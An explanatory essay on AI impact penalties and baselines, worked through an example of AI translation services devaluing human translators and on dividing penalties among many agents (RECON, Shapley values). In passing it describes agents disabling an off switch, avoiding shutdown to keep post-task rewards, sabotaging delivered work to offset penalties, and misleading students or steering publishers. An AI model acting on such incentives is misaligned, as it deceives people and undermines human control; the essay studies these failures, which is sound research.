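Krakovna and colleagues identified this problem with a vase. An agent puts it on a conveyor belt, and a few steps later it falls off and breaks. When the agent acts, the vase is still whole. When the vase breaks, the agent's latest action makes no difference. Their remedy is the *inaction rollout*, which simulates both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compares them along the way. In place of $V$ it uses a weighted average of all the later values:

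$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V(s_{+k})$$

Here $s_{+k}$ is the state that follows $s$ after $k$ steps of inaction, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. An earlier version of the idea compared the two worlds at one fixed moment, so it did not count anything that happened later.

Rollouts count the whole loss from the closure, less the discount for delay, against the job that tips the schools into closing. This can work fairly well for a single seller with good foresight. If we ignore the discount and set $\lambda$ at 10, each ordinary job still clears 0.5, but the 600th brings an extra penalty of 300, and the 401 jobs from there to the end would clear only about 200 in total. The service therefore stops at 599 and the schools survive. With $\lambda$ at 1, the extra penalty would be only 30 and the service would carry on. In practice nobody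 can say which job will put students off, and a model that places the tipping point at job 900 will let the schools close.

Another weakness of rollouts is that they assume the agent does nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the agent can't plan its landing because the simulation has it do nothing after takeoff. A simulated translation service likewise takes one more job and then stops. If translators would recover once it stopped, the simulation counts a recovery that won't happen, because the real service plans to take hundreds more jobs. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent intends to do next.

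Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so, as Krakovna and colleagues note, the car won't be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, if a service that has replaced nearly every translator skipped a job late in the run, no human would be left to take it and the book would go untranslated. The penalty for doing that job therefore falls to zero just when the damage has become hard to undo.

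For the car, a better default would be to follow the road. The closest equivalent for a seller might be to bid at the going rate, so that the penalty covers only the effect of undercutting, but then someone has to pick the rate. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions another reference point proposed for judging performance, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human. For a translation service, that human would presumably be the operator, who would bid for the same jobs.

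### Paying for the same loss at every step

The inaction baseline is the market as it would be had the service never arrived, so $V$ stays at 100 there. After $t$ jobs the gap is $0.05t$, and the service pays for the whole gap at every step, old losses included. Over the run this comes to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}0.05\,t=0.05\times 500{,}500=25{,}025$$

This penalty grows with the total, but the part that depends on the next job doesn't. At the last step, the gap is 50 if the service takes the job and 49.95 if it doesn't.

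How long each loss keeps being counted matters more. The first job's loss of 0.05 is counted at each of 1,000 steps, for a total of 50 against a fee of 1. The last job's loss is counted only once. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the service knows when the run ends, it would take only the last nineteen jobs. The first job is worth taking only if $\lambda$ is below 0.02, and at that level all the others are too. Values in between do limit the number of jobs, but they do so according to how close the run is to its end, which is unrelated to how the translators are doing.

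The better-known fault of this baseline is *offsetting*. Once the service has its fee, it can reduce every later penalty by pushing the market back to where it would have been. If it undoes the effect of the first job right after being paid, it avoids a penalty of 0.05 at each of the remaining 999 steps, or 49.95 in total, and keeps its fee of 1. It could do this by paying into a fund that brings translators new work, or by corrupting the text it delivered so that the publisher has to hire a human to redo the book. If both raise $V$ by 0.05, they reduce the penalty by the same amount.

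*Worrying about the Vase*, an early post on side effects, describes the original form of the same problem. If a penalty treats saving a vase and breaking one as equal departures from what would have happened, it leads the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then smash it.

Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues retell an example in which an agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, so the wind knocks over a vase indoors. We want the agent to close the door, but the stepwise baseline with rollouts gives it no reason to, because it penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. The same problem applies to the translators' fund. A service that takes a job and later repairs the damage still gets a penalty of 0.05 if only losses count, and 0.10 if gains count too.

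Lindner and colleagues conclude that the existing baselines either allow both good and bad offsetting or remove both, and that a new one is needed. They consider a fix from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, which keeps the inaction baseline and continues to reward the agent for as long as the task stays finished. A translation service that earned something every day for each intact book would have less reason to corrupt one. But a reward large enough to prevent sabotage may also be large enough to make harmful jobs worthwhile, and many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that earns rewards after the work is done also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

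They suggest using a causal map of the task. The agent could not undo anything that follows from completing the task, such as the vase being whole, but could undo anything it had disturbed along the way, such as the open door. This works well for shopping but badly for translators, because their loss follows directly from the task. Once the book is translated, the publisher doesn't need a human to translate it. A strict reading would forbid both the fund and the sabotage.

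The repeated penalties, at least, can be avoided by penalizing the change in an agent's distance from the baseline. *All's Well That Ends Well* studies such penalties and proves that their total depends only on the agent's final impact. In the translation market, the penalty would be 0.05 for each job and 50 for the run, as under the stepwise baseline, but an agent that repaired the damage would have its penalties canceled. Sabotage would also cancel a penalty, but only 0.05 rather than 49.95.

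The proof uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which can make a distant penalty negligible. If $d$ is the agent's distance from the baseline, the penalty at each step is $\gamma\,d(s_{t+1};b_{t+1})-d(s_t;b_t)$, and the discounted total over $T$ steps is $\gamma^T d(s_T;b_T)$. An agent that discounts the future by 1% per job would value a final loss of 50, a thousand jobs away, at about 0.002. It would also discount its distant fees, but it would collect the early ones at nearly full value, while the total penalty depends only on the final distance, discounted over all thousand jobs.

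### Charging the service for other people's changes

The starting-state baseline compares today's market with the market on the day the service arrived. Suppose that during the run readers also turn from novels to television, which lowers $V$ by a further 20. The gap at the end is 70, and the service is penalized for all of it. The service then has a reason to keep readers away from television. It would also have a reason to keep out any company that launched a cheaper service, so a penalty meant to protect translators would encourage the service to defend its own market. Researchers call this *interference*.

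Measuring from the starting value of 100 can also understate the loss. If a fashion for foreign fiction adds 20 to $V$ while the service takes away 50, $V$ ends at 70 and the measured loss is only 30. The inaction baseline gives the correct loss of 50, since without the service $V$ would have reached 120.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that irreversible events often make it impossible for an agent to preserve its ability to return to the starting state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting-state baseline because it penalises changes that the agent didn't cause. The paper adopts the stepwise baseline instead, partly because it penalises each action only once and gives no penalty for doing nothing.

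### What the small worlds tested

These faults came to light in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated rooms made of squares in which a learning agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used three of them to compare the baselines:

- In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt, and it should leave the dish alone.
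- In the vase world, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. It should then not put the vase back.
- In the box world, a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes it into a corner for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent could still move it back.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the experimenters averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour they wanted to avoid. Relative reachability with discounting and attainable utility with both gains and losses penalised gave similar results, which the table shows.

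| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | fails: takes the dish off the belt | passes | passes |
| Inaction | passes | fails: puts the vase back | passes |
| Stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes |

In two of the three worlds, an agent with no penalty did better than agents penalized against the wrong baseline. It scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, while the failing baselines scored 0 in both.

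The box world instead tested the measure of deviation. A simpler measure, *unreachability*, considers only how hard it has become to return to the baseline state. It failed under every baseline because moving the box at all made the exact original state unreachable and brought the maximum penalty, so the agent received no further penalty for choosing the corner. Unreachability also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so a seller that had permanently driven one translator out of the trade could drive out the rest without any added penalty.

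These experiments show that the bad incentives are real and that the stepwise baseline avoids them in simple cases, but the setup helped the penalties considerably. The agents had a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty in each world, the experimenters also tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what they really wanted. Nobody has such a score for a labour market. The experiments also didn't test harm that builds up, because each world contained only one thing to damage.

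Recent research has mostly extended these methods rather than replaced their baselines, though some of it uses different methods. A translation service today would run on language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on unwanted changes by such agents has been done during evaluation. One evaluation, for instance, simulates an agent's tools so that researchers can find risky actions without causing damage. That kind of test detects individual actions that are risky, and none of the thousand translations is risky by itself.

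### Whose options the measure counts

Relative reachability and attainable utility are both versions of one formula, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

$$d(s_t;b_t)=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(V_x(b_t)-V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The sum runs over sources of value $x$. Here $V_x$ is how well the agent could do by that source, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines how to treat gains and losses.

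In relative reachability, the sources are the possible states, all weighted equally, and $f$ ignores gains. The score for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ is:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ if the agent follows the plan $\pi$. A discount $\gamma_r$ below 1 makes distant states count for less. If $\gamma_r$ equals 1, it matters only whether the agent can reach a state.

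For attainable utility, the sources are a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible goals, each with its own reward function $r$, and $V_r$ is the most reward the agent could still collect by pursuing that goal:

$$d_{AU}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(b_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Krakovna and colleagues use an example with two vases to show how relative reachability treats repeated harm. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are four possible states, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. With both intact, it can reach all four states. After breaking one, it can reach only two, which gives a penalty of 1/2. Breaking the second removes one more state and adds 1/4 to the penalty.

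With ten vases, the same arithmetic gives a penalty of about 0.001 for the tenth. If the vases were ten translators whom the service could drive out of the trade but never bring back, the first departure would carry the largest penalty and the last almost none. A rule for losses that add up needs a penalty that grows with each departure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback, which could correct this if people thought to give weight to the survival of a whole profession.

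Both measures also count the agent's own options, not the translators'. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the future-task method also counts the agent's own options. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers defining impact by the goals humanity can attain, but sets this aside as too complicated and uses the agent's own attainable goals as a proxy.

The proxy is reasonable for a household robot. If it smashes a vase, neither the robot nor the owner can use the vase again. In a market, the service's options can grow while the translator's shrink, because the fee that the translator loses is income for the service. Attainable utility penalises gains, so it would penalise the service for growing richer. But it would apply the same penalty to a fee from a customer who could never have afforded a human translator, and whose order cost nobody anything. A measure that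 ignores gains would penalise neither fee.

Penalising gains is meant to stop an agent from accumulating power. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a world with an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction left it alone. But they note that penalising both directions also makes agents slower to make changes that people want.

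Lindner and colleagues explain why the kind of change matters as well as its size. They imagine a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty based on the total mass of its waste. The controller picks the process that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic. A penalty on the number of translation jobs lost could similarly steer the service towards a few large contracts, which are the ones translators depend on for their income.

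Suppose the designer solves these problems and measures the options of everyone affected, including buyers. Suppose also that each job gives buyers exactly the 0.05 it takes from translators, as a pure price effect does. The same 1,000 jobs can then produce very different total penalties.

| What the stepwise penalty counts | Charge per job | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Translators' losses only | 0.05 | 50 |
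| Each group's losses, ignoring gains | 0.05 | 50 |
| Each group's gains and losses, both as charges | 0.10 | 100 |
| Translators and buyers added together first | 0 | 0 |

The last row is roughly how an economist would treat the case, since the money has only changed hands. It fairly describes society's total but hides the halving of the translators' prospects. Counting each group separately makes that loss visible again. The 2025 paper on considerate self-imagination likewise penalises only negative changes. But a penalty on one group's losses would fall on every seller who offers a better price, including a new bakery that undercuts the old one across the street.

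### When the harm runs through other people's choices

Translators in the example lose income because publishers switch to the AI service, and the profession later shrinks because students choose other degrees. The service causes these losses only through other people's choices, so a designer has to decide whether the agent is responsible for how people respond to it.

If it does, the agent may become *clingy*, which is the word *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* uses for an agent that is penalized for everyone's effects as well as its own, and so has a reason to control everyone else. In the post's example, a machine pushes a vase to the left, and a human then decides to break it. A simple comparison with inaction counts the breakage against the machine, because the human could not have broken the vase where it stood before. The post's remedy allows for the human changing their mind.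 It compares worlds turn by turn, and tries to separate what happens only because the machine acted from what the human chose to do.

This creates the opposite problem, as the author acknowledges. An agent that isn't penalized for human reactions can avoid the penalty by getting people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. One commenter thought that penalizing the agent for reactions might be less dangerous than it sounds, because keeping people's behavior fixed is itself a large effect, so the penalty might just teach the agent not to influence people unduly. The author suspected that there was no neutral way to settle the matter, but had a hunch that a better answer might resemble the Shapley value, a method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

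All of the harm from devaluation passes through choices that other people make, which is only an awkward corner case in the vase example. If the penalty excludes the effects of those choices, it is zero for all 1,000 jobs. If it includes them, it is 50, and the service gains a reason to influence publishers and students as well as manage its own work. It might send clients back to human translators, or mislead students about their prospects so that they keep enrolling.

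The post raises the question of how anyone could distinguish, without a value judgment, between a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and a machine that does something, after which someone decides to break it. Judges such as Holt and Bowen used value judgments to make this distinction, and by their standard a publisher who switches to a cheaper translation is choosing freely. A penalty based on the courts' distinction would therefore not apply to any of the service's 1,000 jobs.

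## Many agents, each harmless alone: dividing a joint penalty

In the earlier example, a single AI translation service took all 1,000 jobs and cut the translators' attainable value $V$ from 100 to 50. Suppose instead that ten companies each run such a service. All ten charge the same low price, and each can start enough copies of its software to do every job by itself. Each company gets 100 jobs, and the translators' $V$ still falls by 50.

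If one of the ten shuts down, its customers move to the other nine, and $V$ stays at 50. The *marginal impact* of a seller is the difference it makes with everything else held fixed, and here it is zero. The *joint impact* is the difference all ten make together, compared with a world in which none of them sells anything. Let $L(S)$ be the translators' loss when the sellers in the set $S$ are active, and let $N$ be the set of all ten. Then

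$$L(N)-L(N\setminus\{i\})=50-50=0\quad\text{for every seller } i,\qquad L(N)-L(\varnothing)=50-0=50$$

An inaction baseline computed separately for each agent measures only that agent's marginal impact. The designer of each of the ten services compares the market with what it would be had that service never existed, finds no difference and subtracts nothing, so the total penalty is zero. The stepwise baseline also gives zero, because a rival takes any job that a service skips. Simulating the future doesn't change this, because the nine rivals still take those jobs in the simulation. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

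Each service's marginal impact is zero because the others have enough spare capacity to take over its jobs. If each could handle only 100 jobs, removing one would send 100 jobs back to human translators, its marginal impact would be 5, and the ten penalties would add up to 50. Human rivals are usually closer to this limited-capacity case. Software is closer to the spare-capacity case when its operator can copy it at will, so the ease of copying that lets AI sellers take over a whole market also makes each of them look harmless.

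Even removing all ten companies may not reveal the loss. If an eleventh would enter as soon as they left, the ten together also make no difference. The comparison has to be with a world that has no AI sellers, present or future.

### Torturers, stabbers and shares of a total

Philosophers have argued about this puzzle for decades, mostly using cases from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. The blogger Julian Sanchez summarizes the best-known one. In the first scenario, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch on a machine that causes his own victim agony. In the second, each torturer turns a dial that raises the current in all thousand machines by an amount too small for any victim to feel. The victims suffer just as much, but each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers in the second scenario act just as wrongly as those in the first.

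Parfit's explanation, in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), is that judging an act only by its own effects is a mistake. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends a version of this claim that gives no moral weight to merely taking part.

Each torturer's act is too weak to matter on its own, but any of the ten sellers could cause the whole loss alone. The killing of Julius Caesar is a closer parallel to the sellers' case. *Impure non-identity problem* (Tomlin, 2022) uses it as an example of overdetermined harm. One stab was enough to kill Caesar, so he would have died even if Brutus had stayed at home. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than if you had not acted, none of the stabbers harmed him. A real market for AI translation can combine both problems, because each job does little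 damage and each seller is replaceable.

Parfit's approach counts the total, since the ten sellers as a set cause a loss of 50. This doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Unlike torture, competition is something companies have a privilege to engage in, and buyers gain from it. A rule for markets also has to set how much each member of the set should pay, and Parfit rejected the obvious method of assigning each one a fixed share of the total.

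Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives an example of the problem with shares. Five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems justified in joining the group rather than saving someone else, who then dies. A share of the total doesn't measure what would change if one person acted differently. In the translation market, a seller who left would spare the translators nothing, even if its share of their loss were 5.

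### The chance of tipping the balance

Kagan argues instead that each act makes a difference in expectation, and he illustrates this with a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering one, and then another 25 chickens suffer. The expected harm is $\tfrac{1}{25}\times 25=1$ chicken. It is the same for any order size, because a larger order is less likely to be triggered but harms proportionally more chickens.

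More precisely, a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken, none of them makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, because without that purchase the next shopper would have been the fiftieth.

This reasoning works in some markets. Suppose translation schools will close once AIs have taken a certain number of jobs, and translators will then lose a further 30. The tipping point is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 jobs. If any job an AI skips would go to a human, each job an AI takes adds 0.03 to the expected loss. Penalties on expected impact would then add up to 30 over all the jobs, even if nobody knows which job is the tipping point.

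The ten sellers fall under an exception that Kagan accepts. He imagines a phone call from the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption", who prove to a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The shopper then knows that buying one more chicken will change nothing, and Kagan agrees that no one can object to the purchase because of its effect on the chickens. A company that knows its nine rivals have spare capacity is in the shopper's position.

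Uncertainty about the rivals doesn't help much. Suppose each seller has a 50% chance of dropping out, independently of the others. A seller that stays makes a difference only if all nine others drop out, a 1 in 512 chance, so its expected impact is about 0.1. Even if all ten stay, their penalties add up to about 1, against a loss of 50.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences more generally. He also notes that in such cases an individual's choice seems to make no difference to the outcome and to violate no one's rights. The ten sellers fit this description, so an impact penalty and a court can both miss them.

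Kagan also denies that a large harm could consist entirely of steps that nobody can feel. In his example, a victim is asked after each of a thousand switches whether he is in pain. If no switch felt different from the one before, the victim would still answer no at the end. But by then he is in agony, so at least one switch must have made a difference he could feel. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, credits the philosopher Julia Nefsky with finding serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument, but still thinks the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind.

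This dispute matters to a translator whose rates fall a cent at a time, since it's hard to say which cut ends her career. It doesn't matter much for the ten sellers, because their market has a sharp threshold between no AI seller and one, and with ten sellers it is well past that point. Even if Kagan is right that there is always a threshold, no seller has a reason to stop.

### Helping without making a difference

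Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will be driven out to the men so they can share the water equally. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little for him to notice, but Nefsky thinks adding it can still make real progress towards relieving their thirst. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, compares this with voting. People sometimes see their vote as real progress towards a candidate's victory without thinking the result will depend on it.

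She argues that an appeal to "doing your part" can't replace this kind of answer. If a pint of water doesn't help, it's unclear why pouring it in counts as doing your part. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, then holding up a banner would do just as well.

Nefsky's account fits the early growth of an AI market fairly well. While it's still open whether enough publishers will switch, a new service can help cause the devaluation even if its own entry isn't decisive. The account fits much less well once nine services can already do all the work. Nefsky illustrates a useless contribution with a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. A ten-dollar bill buys two bars, and the other two dollars buy nothing. A tenth seller with the same price and unlimited copies seems to contribute about as little as those two dollars.

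*What is the point of helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases, and that if we do have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies. Even if Nefsky is right, a designer would still need a way to set the size of each agent's penalty, because a reason not to help cause a loss doesn't determine that amount.

The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if others are certain to cause a harm whatever you do, there is no point in holding back, and a moral theory is right to excuse you for taking part. On this view, the theory has a problem only if the harm comes from people who are all following it successfully. By this test, a penalty of zero is reasonable for one careful AI seller among nine reckless ones, but it fails as a rule for every seller, because ten sellers that all follow their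 per-agent penalties perfectly still cause the entire loss.

### How RECON divides a penalty

Engineers have a similar problem with robots that share a workspace. One warehouse robot that carries a large shelf through a narrow corridor is no trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, compute a penalty for the whole group and then divide it. Their algorithm, RECON (short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), is part of a process with four steps:

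1. Each robot works out the best way to do its own task and ignores the side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for what the robots would do together. If the penalty is within a set tolerance, the process stops.
3. A second central component divides the penalty among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot plans again, with its share of the penalty as a secondary objective. The task still comes first, so the penalty only affects the choice among plans that do the task well enough.

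To assign blame, RECON considers what each robot could have changed while the others stayed as they were. It looks only at features that bear on the harm, such as the size of the shelf a robot is carrying, and only at situations the robots could actually have reached. Let $R_N(s)$ be the joint penalty in state $s$, $R_N^*$ the largest joint penalty possible, and $m_i(s)$ the lowest joint penalty that robot $i$ could have brought about by changing its own part. The robot's blame score $b_i$ and its charge $B_i$ are

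$$b_i(s)=\tfrac12\big(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-m_i(s)\big),\qquad B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the charges always add up to the joint penalty.

Suppose two robots cause a joint penalty of 6, and the largest possible penalty, $R_N^*$, is 10. The first could have cut the joint penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, while the second could not have reduced it at all. Their blame scores are 7 and 5, so their shares of the penalty are 3.5 and 2.5. The first robot gets the larger share, as intended, because it had a better alternative. But the second still gets 2.5, because every robot's score includes $R_N^*$. Rustagi and Saisubramanian include it to keep each share between zero and the joint penalty.

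These penalties apply to the robots' original plans, so they may not cover new side effects that appear when the robots change those plans. A generalised version of RECON therefore uses the penalties to train a model that predicts penalties in situations the robots haven't met. The model can also be trained on the alternatives RECON evaluated when assigning blame.

### Three simulations and two robots

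Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in three simulated settings, with five different layouts of each:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples from the seabed. Several of them carrying samples close to coral may damage it with chemical residue.
- Kitchen robots make tomato and onion soup while a fifth of the team cleans. The garbage bins smell and attract flies, so the robots should keep anything used for the soup away from them.
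- Warehouse robots fetch shelves, take them to a counter and return them. Several large shelves in one narrow corridor get in the way of people working there.

The tests on teams of 25 let between 10% and 100% of the robots change their plans, starting with those that had the most blame. RECON reduced the side effects without needing most of the team to change. When half the robots in each team changed plans, every version of RECON left a lower joint penalty than the two rival methods. These were the *difference reward*, which compares the joint result with and without a particular agent, and a *considerate reward*, which balances each robot's own task against the effect on others. RECON was slower than both. With 100 robots, it took about 4 minutes in the underwater setting and 205 minutes in the kitchen, compared with about 3 and 174 minutes for difference rewards.

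They also ran the underwater task with two real wheeled robots on an indoor map whose layout made some side effects unavoidable. They measured what share of the states the robots encountered had side effects.

| Method | Side-effect encounters | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (task only) | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |
| RECON, generalised version | 10.33% | 5.33 |

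The considerate robots did worse than robots that ignored side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that a small team receives smaller joint penalties, so each robot is less cautious. RECON's result is impressive but comes from two robots on one map. It also comes from the version that learns to predict penalties in new situations, so the blame formula can't explain the whole gap of more than 28 percentage points between RECON and difference rewards.

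How agents respond to a penalty may matter as much as how the designer divides it. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues studied robots that make loud noise when neighbours push boxes at the same time. Letting neighbouring robots choose their actions together worked better than methods without collaboration, including one that split the joint penalty equally within each group. But if ten competing companies coordinated in this way, agreeing which of them would hold back to keep translation prices up, they would be running a cartel.

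### Charging the ten sellers

Now put the translation market into RECON's formula. The joint penalty is the translators' loss of 50, which is also the largest possible. A seller that withdrew alone would leave the loss at 50, so $m_i=50$ for each of them. Every blame score is therefore $\tfrac12(50+\epsilon)$, or about 25, and every seller pays

$$\frac{25}{10\times 25}\times 50=5$$

RECON registers the total loss that the per-agent baselines miss. But the part of the formula that measures what a seller could have changed is zero for all ten sellers. The penalty comes entirely from the constant in everyone's score, so each seller gets the equal share that Parfit and Kagan rejected.

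A seller that withdraws alone is still charged 5, because the loss is still 50, the seller still can't reduce it, and an idle robot still counts as part of the team. If companies subtracted their charges, multiplied by $\lambda$, from their fees, a seller would make $100-5\lambda$ by staying and $-5\lambda$ by leaving alone, so staying would be better by 100 for any $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were above 20, all ten sellers would be better off leaving together, since the loss and the charges would both disappear, but no seller would gain by leaving first.

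RECON's order of priorities makes the penalty even less effective. A warehouse robot puts its task first, and if a seller's task is to win as many jobs as it can, no penalty will make it give one up. The designer could require sellers to accept some loss of business. But the experimenters chose which robots should change plans by ranking their blame, and that ranking can't select among ten sellers who are equally to blame. If half of them withdrew anyway, the other half would take over their work.

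Difference rewards give the same result as the per-agent inaction baseline. Removing one seller doesn't change the joint loss, so that seller's charge is zero.

The *Shapley value*, which the author of an early post on side effects guessed might help, gives a different answer. Imagine that the sellers enter an empty market one at a time, and record how much the loss grows when each arrives. Then average the results over every possible order of arrival:

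$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(L(S\cup\{i\})-L(S)\big)$$

Here $n$, the number of sellers, is 10. In each ordering, the first seller adds 50 and the rest add nothing. Each seller comes first in a tenth of the orderings, so each pays 5.

| Method | Charge to each of ten active sellers | Total | Charge to one that withdraws alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-agent inaction baseline or difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
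| RECON | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 50 | 0 |

A seller that withdraws adds nothing in any order, so its Shapley charge falls to zero and the other nine pay about 5.56 each. (A designer could get the same result from RECON by removing withdrawn sellers from the list.) Withdrawing therefore saves a seller money, and each seller stays only while $\lambda$ is below 20, the same all-or-nothing threshold as in the market with one seller.

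Shapley values also need far more information. For ten sellers, the calculation requires the loss for each of 1,024 possible combinations, and for a hundred sellers there are more than $10^{30}$. Rustagi and Saisubramanian judge that the method takes too much computation for a few hundred robots. In a market, the data would be insufficient even with far fewer sellers, because nobody can observe what translators would earn if only the second, fifth and ninth companies had existed.

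The Shapley value also doesn't depend on how much each company sells. If one company had done 991 jobs and the other nine had done one each, all ten would still pay 5, because any of them could have served the whole market. That may fairly describe their power to cause the loss, but the companies with one job would find it very strange to be charged as much as the company with 991.

### What a warehouse has and a market lacks

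RECON relies on a monitor that can calculate the harm from each combination of actions, using a harm function that either a designer supplied or the system learned from people. This is realistic for a blocked corridor. Choudhury and colleagues also assume perfect human feedback and immediate side effects. A labour-market monitor would have to estimate what translators would have earned without any AI services, and separate the losses caused by AI from those caused by falling book sales and changing tastes. Some of the damage, such as the closure of translation schools, would appear only years later.

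The robots also accept the monitor's charges and change their plans, because one organisation designed the system to work that way. Companies would dispute the harm function and their share of the penalty, and they would have reasons to hide information. They also compete for the same jobs, so each company's profit depends on what the others do. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that each robot's task reward in RECON depends only on its own state and actions, and they hope to relax this assumption in future work.

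A warehouse robot can often take another route and still deliver its shelf, but a translation company can't do its job without taking the work from a human. RECON also assumes that robots cause side effects when they act together, but few or none when they act alone. A thousand small sellers might fit that assumption, but each of the ten large ones would cause the full loss even if it were the only seller.

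Finally, the experiments use a harm function that levels off as more robots join in. For one kind of feature and one value of it, the penalty is proportional to

$$\log(\alpha N+1)$$

where $N$ is the number of robots involved and $\alpha$ sets how sensitive the penalty is to that number. With $\alpha=1$ and natural logarithms, the first robot adds about 0.69 and the eleventh only 0.09. This makes sense for a corridor, which ten robots block about as thoroughly as eleven.

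The translators' loss also levels off as sellers are added, because one seller can do all the work. But the loss probably grows faster as the AI services take more jobs. If a designer put the number of lost jobs into the logarithm, the penalty would give the least weight to the final job losses that end a profession.

### How many agents is one model?

All these methods need a list of agents, and whether a penalty registers the loss can depend on that list. Suppose the ten companies all rent the same AI model from one developer, and no other model could replace it. If the designer counts each of the thousands of running copies as an agent, or each of the ten companies, every agent has a marginal impact of zero. If the designer counts the model as one agent, its marginal impact is 50, because without it the translators would keep their work. If a rival developer had an equally good model,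 the first model's marginal impact would be zero too.

The count also affects who pays. Suppose someone adds ninety shell companies, none of which ever sells a translation, to RECON's list. A hundred agents now have equal blame scores, so each owes 0.5. The ten real sellers pay 5 between them instead of 50, and the other 45 falls on companies with no money.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines the legal side of this problem. It describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which the AI system Claude offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection. The user accepts, and Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AIs routed the connection through a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and it isn't clear whether the original Claude and its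 copies were one agent or eighteen.

They distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin identity* connects each AI action to a human who may be responsible for it. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the AI agents themselves when their owners can't realistically control them.

To provide both, Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its secure digital certificate. They expect these AIs to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste the A-corp's money and computing power. Over time, they argue, A-corps whose AIs choose badly will fail, and the survivors will behave like single agents.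 This prediction is theoretical, as no A-corps exist yet.

Thin identity would help with the ninety shells, since a regulator could trace them to their owners and bill the owners. But *How to Count AIs* is mainly about finding the AI that did something wrong. In the translation market, a perfect register would list ten lawful sellers, each with a marginal impact of zero. Thick identity would distinguish the sellers by their goals, which may have nothing to do with how easily one could replace another.

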